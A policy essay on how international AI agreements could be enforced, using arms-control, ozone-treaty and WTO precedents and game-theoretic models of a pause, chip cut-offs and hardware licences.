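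Uneven punishment is common in arms control. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, finds that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their facilities if their treaty memberships suggested that they broadly supported non-proliferation. Kaplow argues that other governments think such a country is easier to persuade and less dangerous if persuasion fails. Leniency may be sensible in a single case, but it gives a would-be violator a reason to sign every treaty available. Kaplow (2014) also finds that a regime's record of violations affects how well members comply later, at least where each member's compliance depends on the others'. If so, overlooking a friend's violation can weaken other members' compliance even if the friend does little harm.

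### What inspectors could see

Detection in the nuclear regime was patchy for decades. The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections through a safeguards agreement, which should take effect within 18 months. Kaplow reports that the average delay was nearly ten years and that only 55% of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995. Many of the late members probably had little to inspect, but the delays show that members were reluctant to punish each other even for missing paperwork.

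A more serious gap appeared in Iraq, where inspectors found a large undeclared weapons programme after the Gulf War. They had concentrated on the facilities that Iraq declared. In response, the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more sites and take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Verifying a limit on AI training would raise the same problem, since counting operations at registered data centres would miss those at unregistered ones. Chips may be easier to hide than a nuclear plant in that they leave no radioactive traces, although tens of thousands of them still need a great deal of electricity.

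Peaceful trade can help with detection. Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to have secret weapons work discovered and had more to lose from sanctions. This is another reason to keep AI developers as cloud customers, because an enforcer can monitor its customers and harm them by cutting off their computing power.

### A trade ban that protected the countries imposing it

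The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also agreed to ban trade with non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to make countries join.

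Barrett thinks the threat to ban trade with outsiders was credible because of leakage. If members stopped making CFCs but kept trading with outsiders, production would move to the outsiders' factories. Members would lose the business, and the CFCs would still damage the ozone layer. A ban therefore protected members as well as punishing outsiders. If it cost members 20 in lost trade but prevented 25 in losses from leakage, they would be better off imposing it even if the outsiders never gave in.

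The benefit of preventing leakage disappears when the target complies, which makes it better than *D*, the benefit an enforcer gets from slowing down a rival. Once the outsider joins and cuts its own production, there is no leakage left to prevent. A ban would then only leave members 20 worse off, so they would have good reason to lift it.

A ban like this also gets stronger as more countries join. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries of equal size, each would save 40 by staying outside the treaty and lose 1 for every member that refused to trade with it. An outsider would do better to stay out if only 30 countries had joined, but would do better to join once more than 40 had.

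Some of this might work for compute. If a safety rule slowed down the laboratories that obeyed it, a laboratory that broke the rule could take their customers, so they would benefit from having it cut off. But Nvidia or Amazon would lose the sale and bear much of the cost, while rival laboratories got the protection. In the ozone case, the leading CFC producers stood to gain from the switch because, Barrett notes, they were best placed to develop and make the replacements, and the treaty opened markets for these as it closed the old ones. Chip companies have no comparable product to sell to a laboratory that has to stop training. Under the ozone treaty, rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion to a fund by July 2007.

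Barrett contrasts Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, whose punishments were not credible. A country that exceeded its limit had to make extra cuts in the next period equal to 130% of the excess. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one or fail to comply again. Members could also bar a violator from trading emission permits. Barring a large seller would raise permit prices for buyers, and barring a large buyer would hurt sellers, so some members would always have a reason to object. A coalition that agreed to stop selling chips to a large customer would face the same objection from the members that earned the most from those sales.

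In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. In 2019, they traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples from South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell without trade sanctions. This suggests that exposure can be enough when a government has little at stake in the violation. China had already committed to ending CFC production, and the small foam factories using the gas were not central to its economic plans. China would probably respond less readily to evidence against one of its leading AI developers.

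### Ecuador's unused right to retaliate

The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves punishment to the members harmed by a violation. If a government loses a case and does not comply, the winner can ask permission to withdraw trade concessions worth up to the harm it suffers.

During the 1990s the European Community favoured bananas from former European colonies. Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, joined the United States and three other countries in winning a WTO complaint against this policy. The United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade, and the WTO authorised $191.4 million in April 1999, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS27*. The United States then put high tariffs on selected European goods. In 2000 Ecuador also won the right to retaliate, for $201.6 million a year, but never used it.

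That sum was about 1% of Ecuador's national income and less than 0.01% of the European Union's. Tariffs of that size would have raised the price of machinery and other supplies that Ecuadorian businesses needed, while hardly anyone in Europe would have noticed them. Ecuador therefore asked to withdraw other benefits, such as protection for European sound recordings, industrial designs and regional product names. The WTO's *Decision by the Arbitrators* (2000) covers how such a suspension could work without affecting other countries' rights. Copying European music would have cost Ecuador much less than tariffs, but it would have been legally awkward and might have damaged relations with a major customer.

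In 2001 Ecuador settled for a promise that Europe would move to a tariff-only system by 1 January 2006, according to the American trade office, USTR. On that day Europe introduced a tariff of €176 a tonne, but also let in 775,000 tonnes a year from its former colonies duty-free. Ecuador had to complain again, and the dispute lasted until a new agreement in December 2009. Taylor, an American law professor, finds that other governments that lost cases have also used gaps in the rules to put off complying for long periods, sometimes permanently.

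The outcome was different when the European Union made the threat. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in March 2002, and the WTO ruled against it. The EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett takes this as a model of effective enforcement and argues that trade retaliation is credible because it harms only the target. That was evidently untrue for Ecuador. A large importer can pass some of a tariff's cost on to foreign sellers, who may lower their prices to keep its business, whereas a small importer pays nearly all of it.

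Even in the steel case, American producers had 21 months of protection, and WTO retaliation doesn't recover past losses. Barrett suspects this delay made breaking the rules worthwhile for the United States.

The country that controls a chokepoint is in a much stronger position than Ecuador, since withholding a chip nobody else makes does more harm than taxing imports. But most members of a broad AI agreement would have no chokepoint. Malaysia, for example, could discover that an American laboratory was breaking the rules and have no affordable way to punish it. As a partial remedy, Mexico proposed in 2002 that the WTO let a winning country transfer its right to retaliate to another member that could use it. WTO members have not adopted the idea. For compute, it would help only if the member receiving the right was willing to act against its own suppliers' interests.

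### Does compliance depend on punishment?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments mostly keep to treaties without any threat of punishment. In their view, violations usually happen because a treaty is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. They considered sanctions too costly and too political to be very useful, and preferred clearer rules, technical help, negotiation and openness. They thought a high chance of discovery would itself deter cheating by reducing the expected gain.

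Some cases fit this view. For example, when Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, other countries helped pay to close its factories.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties but think they do so because they promise little. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it has switched to easier pieces. They measure a treaty's difficulty, which they call its depth, by how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

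Their model shows why deeper treaties need harsher punishments. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, both return to the old tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only two periods of punishment. When each period is worth 5% less to the countries than the one before, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Permanent punishment takes away 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19 times the treaty's one-period benefit, so the treaty fails if cheating for one period would gain more than that. The country that punishes also loses its share of the benefit, which gives it a reason to forgive early.

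Downs and colleagues also find little depth in many well-known agreements. The first American–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at about their existing number. The second would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Where commitments have deepened, as in trade and European integration, governments have also strengthened enforcement. Under the WTO's predecessor, a losing government could block retaliation, and members authorised it only once. The WTO authorises it almost automatically.

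Their verdict on the Montreal Protocol is harder to accept. They cite research from 1994, including some of Barrett's, suggesting that the treaty mostly wrote down cuts producers were already prepared to make. By 2008 Barrett thought it had made a huge difference, and that protecting the ozone layer looked easy only in hindsight. Both judgements could be right about different years, because members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998. The members may have started with a shallow agreement and deepened it as replacements became cheaper and the trade ban drew in more countries.

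The disagreement matters for compute because AI rules vary so much in depth. A requirement to report large training runs would demand little of a developer, and Chayes and Chayes's methods might be enough to secure compliance. A limit on training would be much deeper if the developer expected to make billions of dollars from the next model. Several years of punctual reporting would therefore be weak evidence that the same developers would respect a limit. The NPT's depth varied by member. It required little of most members, who never wanted nuclear weapons, but South Korea did want them and gave way only under heavy pressure.

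Chayes and Chayes claim that discovery is itself a deterrent, but its effect depends on how others react. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and several countries exceeded the limits. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. The strategist Fred Iklé later raised this problem in an article titled "After Detection—What?"

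Some responses to a forbidden training run wouldn't require anyone to punish the developer. Governments could fix vulnerable software before the model was ready to attack it, or keep the model out of hospitals and power stations. These measures would help most against a developer that relied on surprise, and less against one that wanted to sell a better product. But other developers might decide that the safest response was to resume their own forbidden runs. That would reduce the violator's advantage, as in the numerical example, but it would also bring back the race the agreement was supposed to prevent.

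## Models and designs for enforcing AI agreements

An AI agreement needs a penalty that its members will still want to impose after someone has broken the rules. In the earlier bargaining models, the question was whether an enforcer would rather act than back down. In a lasting agreement, the two sides can also talk after a violation, and both may prefer to skip the penalty and start again.

### When both sides would rather forgive

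Suppose two countries decide every year whether to pause AI development or race. Each earns 3 in a year when both pause and 1 when both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. They could try to protect the pause by threatening to race forever after any violation. A violator would gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. The threat is also credible in the usual sense, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

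But once one country has cheated, both would earn 1 a year forever instead of 3. Either could propose a fresh start, and the other would gain by accepting. A country that foresees this will cheat, earn its 4, and then propose a fresh start. Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if no such proposal would ever benefit both countries, so punishing must leave the punisher at least as well off as forgiving would. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, developed formal versions of the idea in 1989.

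A different penalty passes this test. After a violation, the violator pauses for a year while the other country races, and then both pause again. The punisher earns 4 that year instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive. The violator earns nothing that year but still does better to accept the penalty, because by refusing it would gain 1 now and lose 3 the next year. The arrangement works if each country values earnings next year more than a third as much as the same earnings this year.

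A threat to cut off chips usually isn't credible. If a supplier earns 3 a year while trade continues and 2 during a cut-off, it would rather forgive a violation. Requiring the violator to pay to get its supplies back can change that. If the payment is 1.5, a supplier that holds out for it ends up with at least 3.5. Both sides would then do better if the violator paid at once and avoided the cut-off, and the threat would still deter violations as long as the payment was large enough. ZTE's $1 billion fine worked roughly like this. The ozone treaty's trade ban could be credible without a payment, since it protected the countries that imposed it.

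### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The paper is partly a test of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

The game covers a single review period. The countries first agree how much monitoring to pay for, and then each either pauses or secretly continues development. If only one continues, inspectors may discover it in time. The other country then decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

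In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at another 4, and it expects half of that control unless only one country develops AI. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Situation | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
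| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country develops AI alone and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries develop AI | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country keeps waiting while the other develops AI | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a violation can therefore restart and expect 1.0, or wait and expect 0.6. Gan states the general condition for restarting as

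(1 − *p*₂)*χZ* > (*c* − *d*) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*Y*.

The left side is the control that the country would win back, a share *χ* of the total value *Z*, multiplied by its chance of surviving a race. The right side is the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing (*c* − *d*), plus the extra danger to survival multiplied by the value of survival, *Y*. The danger rises from *p*₁ when one country develops AI to *p*₂ when two do. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The left side is larger by 0.4, so the threat to restart is credible.

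Monitoring can deter violations even if it misses most of them. A country's payoff is 2.5 without a secret programme, 3.2 with one that nobody discovers in time, and 1.0 with one that somebody does. Because the possible loss from cheating (1.5) is about twice the possible gain (0.7), a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5)).

A violator would still succeed 68% of the time at that level, so the agreement depends on governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. A government that insisted on catching 90% of violations would need six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost more than three times what the pause is worth to that government.

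Renegotiation is a problem here too, because after a discovery both countries expect 1.0 from the race but could have 2.5 by returning to the pause. Gan rules out a return by assuming that a secret programme can't stop once begun, and acknowledges that the model doesn't solve renegotiation. If the violator could stop and be forgiven, it would lose nothing by getting caught, and only the certainty of discovery would deter it.

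Gan doesn't consider compensation, but it would fit the model. Suppose the violator had to hand over something worth 1, perhaps some of its chips, before both countries resumed the pause. Discovery would then leave the violator with 1.5, and a 41% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. The other country would end up with 3.5, so it would have no reason to waive the compensation. But it would have a motive to invent violations, so neither government could be in charge of the inspectors.

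### Why the agreement expires

Discovery is useful only if it comes before the secret programme has succeeded. Gan measures the available time by how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level of AI, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster, and inspectors have to look harder to find it in time.

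| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will accept a monitoring cost of no more than 1.5. The monitoring cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter violations, but neither country would accept the cost. Plan A's five-year pause would last more than three years beyond this point.

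The exact month depends heavily on Gan's inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes the pause more valuable and extends the agreement's viability to month 25.5. A two-month delay between discovery and response shortens it to month 10.9, so penalties that work slowly, such as a ban on new chips, may not sustain an agreement for as long.

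Chip controls could also help by slowing a follower down. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds about a month and a half to its initial catch-up time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost.

The model assumes that overtaking a frozen leader is decisive, which is especially doubtful. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader but then loses its lead, and the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is very valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

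### Adding a chip cut-off

In Gan's model, the response to a violation is to restart development, not to cut off chips. The calculations below extend the model and are not Gan's results.

Suppose the agreement requires a country that responds to a violation by restarting to cut off the violator's chips too, at an extra cost to itself. Restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so an extra cost above 0.4 would make waiting the better choice. The threat to respond would then no longer be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter a violation. This 0.4 limit is only about a quarter of the 1.5 that the pause is worth to each country.

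The test is stricter if the cut-off is optional, because the country could restart development and keep selling chips. It would impose the cut-off only if doing so also improved its position in the race. Each extra percentage point of expected control is worth 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to it. A cut-off that cost 0.3 would therefore have to raise its expected control from 50% to more than 62.5%.

A credible cut-off would strengthen the agreement considerably. If it took a further 1.0 from a follower that cheated, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough, rather than 32%, and the pause would stay viable until about month 31. But adding the cut-off to the penalty may also stop anyone from imposing that penalty.

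### Would worried leaders enforce?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to enforce an agreement, especially by military force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others.

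In Gan's model, a country responds to a violation by restarting AI development, which is itself dangerous, so greater worry about catastrophe can make the threat less credible. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, a country would rather wait than restart if a race between two countries carried more than a 53% chance of catastrophe. That limit rises to 70% if one country developing AI alone would be just as dangerous as two. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the scenario behind Plan A, in which racing from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. In that case, the leader wouldn't respond to a violation until 6.1 months into the pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable. Its threat is then credible, and the agreement is viable only from that point until month 10.4.

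Barnett's argument is stronger for a cut-off that could stop a dangerous training run, because greater fear of the run makes stopping it more valuable. Even then, a government willing to accept restraint may not be willing to enforce it on others. In the earlier worked example, the enforcer valued the target's compliance at 100, but a full cut-off had only a 20% chance of securing it and cost 50. The same government would accept restraints that reduced its own AI profits by 50 if the agreement were certain to restrain its rival.

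That chance, and the benefit, shrink once the violator has finished training its model. Barnett points out that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy, and that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Worried leaders would have the most reason to impose a cut-off before training ended, when they would also have the least evidence of what the model could do.

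Danger always helps in another game, which concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are security processors that manufacturers would seal into the same tamper-proof enclosure as an AI chip, to prove what the chip was doing or to block forbidden work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a country gets 1 from keeping an agreement, more than 1 from winning a race, and nothing from losing one or from a catastrophe. It keeps the agreement if

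value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to defect wins < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, defecting pays only for a country with a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that limit drops to 56%. (The paper also gives a level of danger above which nobody would defect whatever the odds, but states it incorrectly. By its own inequality, the level is 1 minus 1 ÷ the value of winning. If winning is worth 4, that means a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the printed formula gives 25%.)

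The 74% limit is close to Gan's 68%, but one is the chance of winning the race and the other the chance of escaping detection. More importantly, the flexHEG game assumes that the other side always resumes racing when it detects a defection. That makes sense if losing is as bad as a catastrophe, because a country would have nothing to lose by racing. The paper concedes, however, that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. In Gan's game, a country that waits may lose control but still survive, so it may choose not to respond. The credibility of this kind of threat therefore depends a good deal on how much worse leaders think a catastrophe would be than a defeat.

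### What treaty proposals leave out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches on chips, three include export controls on AI chips, and one would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not how members would penalise a violator or what commercial resistance they would meet, so it can't show whether a government would accept the cost of using these tools.

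*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares proactive enforcement to income tax that employers withhold from wages, and reactive enforcement to collecting unpaid tax afterwards. A chip that blocks forbidden computations is proactive, while a fine on a data centre is reactive. The more violations an agreement prevents, the less often anyone has to decide whether a punishment is worth its cost. Some violations will still occur, and several designs could reduce the cost of responding to them.

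### Smaller penalties

An agreement could set out escalating penalties: first a halt to new chip licences, then a ban on training with rented compute, and finally a full cut-off. The enforcer would lose little by imposing the first penalties, so those threats would be more credible and there would be less reason to renegotiate. For example, an enforcer that would save only 5 units by forgiving a violation, but would put 10 units' worth of reputation at risk, will usually impose the penalty.

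Mild penalties encourage small violations. If a developer loses 10 from the first step and gains 15 from a minor breach, it will commit the breach and accept the penalty. It can also keep its violations just below the level that triggers the next step. The enforcer could make the steps steeper, but then an honest developer might worry that a late report would lead to a full cut-off, and hide mistakes it would otherwise disclose. Publishing the schedule of penalties would reassure honest developers, but it would also show dishonest ones exactly how far they can go.

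### Chip licences that lapse

Most chip bans affect only future deliveries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would stop working unless their owners regularly installed an update, for example every three months. Chips could also require an operating licence that expires. Either method would let an enforcer disable chips that a violator already owned.

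This should reduce the enforcement cost in two ways. First, the supplier has already been paid for the chips, although it may lose later sales. Second, the enforcer doesn't have to order a cut-off, because the chips stop working unless someone approves a renewal. Officials may find it more embarrassing to sign a licence for a known violator than to postpone a punishment. With a three-month cycle, a violator could keep using its chips for another six weeks on average. Shorter cycles would stop violators sooner but create more occasions for a mistaken or malicious refusal.

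Trust is a severe problem because a buyer has to believe that nobody will use the switch in a trade dispute. Chinese regulators were already suspicious enough of Nvidia's H20 to question the company about its security. The flexHEG paper on international security proposes requiring all the approving states to sign any new rules but letting a majority extend existing ones, which would prevent any single state from using the others' chips as leverage.

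With only two approvers, any voting rule for renewing licences can be abused. A violator can renew its own licence if one signature is enough, and if both must sign, either country can shut down the other's data centres over any quarrel by refusing to sign. A third approver that both trusted would help, because requiring two signatures out of three would stop a violator from renewing alone and its rival from blocking alone. The paper warns, however, that two of the three could join forces and make demands of the third.

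Chips could also fall back on basic rules when a licence expired, which would still allow small or approved computations. This would protect hospitals and ordinary businesses from the dispute. It would also reduce the harm to the violator, but a safety rule mainly needs to stop large training runs.

Some proposals go further and have the chips enforce the agreed rules themselves, so that ordinarily nobody has to punish anyone. The flexHEG paper argues that this could make an agreement less stable. If one country secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and it could build a lead while they were unable to respond. If the agreement only verified what chips were doing, the rivals could respond immediately.

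None of this can be in place soon. Petrie and colleagues say engineers still have to solve several technical problems, including how to protect against tampering by governments. Such licences also wouldn't affect chips that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide.

### Sharing the cost and withdrawing benefits

The country that sells the chips bears most of the cost of a cut-off, while every member of an agreement benefits from enforcement. Other members could therefore pay part of that cost. In the earlier worked example, a cut-off was worth 35 to the enforcer and cost it 50. A payment of slightly more than 15 from the others would make the threat credible.

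The supplier would need to trust the members to pay after it had given up its customers, so they would do better to put the money into a fund beforehand. But if the fund paid more than 50, the target would have reason to worry, because the supplier would profit from a cut-off and might look for an excuse to impose one. The payment would have to be between 15 and 50, and the members would have to estimate both limits in advance, even though the supplier has an incentive to exaggerate its losses. Money also wouldn't replace customers who never came back, a loss that American farmers and Caterpillar feared in the 1980s.

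Members could instead withdraw a benefit that costs them money to provide. Suppose an agreement gives a country subsidised computing that is worth 40 to the country and costs the provider 10. Because withdrawing the subsidy saves the provider 10, a threat to withdraw it is easy to believe, but a promise to continue it is harder to believe.

The risk that the provider will stop the subsidy depends on what it gets in return. If it needs the country to keep complying each year, it has good reason to keep paying, because stopping would put that compliance at risk. If the country has already done something irreversible, such as dismantling a data centre, the provider's only reason to keep paying is its reputation. An agreement should therefore spread concessions over time, with each year's benefits matching that year's compliance.

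FlexHEGs could make some benefits irrevocable. A developer could install a model on another country's chips so that the country could use it privately but not copy it, and the developer could not take it back. This would reassure a country that had given up its own AI programme, but withdrawing the model could no longer serve as a penalty. As a compromise, members could keep the models they had already received, and only access to newer ones would depend on good behaviour. Losing that access would be a small penalty at first and a larger one as the old models fell behind.

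### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. At a Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

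Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said the two countries would work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). The most specific commitment, as described by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

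As officials and news reports have described them, these agreements include no inspections and no penalties. The military commitment would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can see a missile launch but not whether an officer or a computer ordered it, and a government could change the software in minutes. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing to it, since few commanders want a machine to start a war without their approval.

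Trump and Xi also disagree about stronger rules. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China gave up little by taking this position while Washington was refusing.

The United States tightened its limits on chips and rented compute in the same week, but it did not present this as a penalty for unsafe conduct. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

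The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. One government could use it to explain a suspicious training run before the other reacted, which would reduce the risk of punishing an innocent developer. If the two countries later add penalties, the channel will also make it easier to agree to forgive a real violation.
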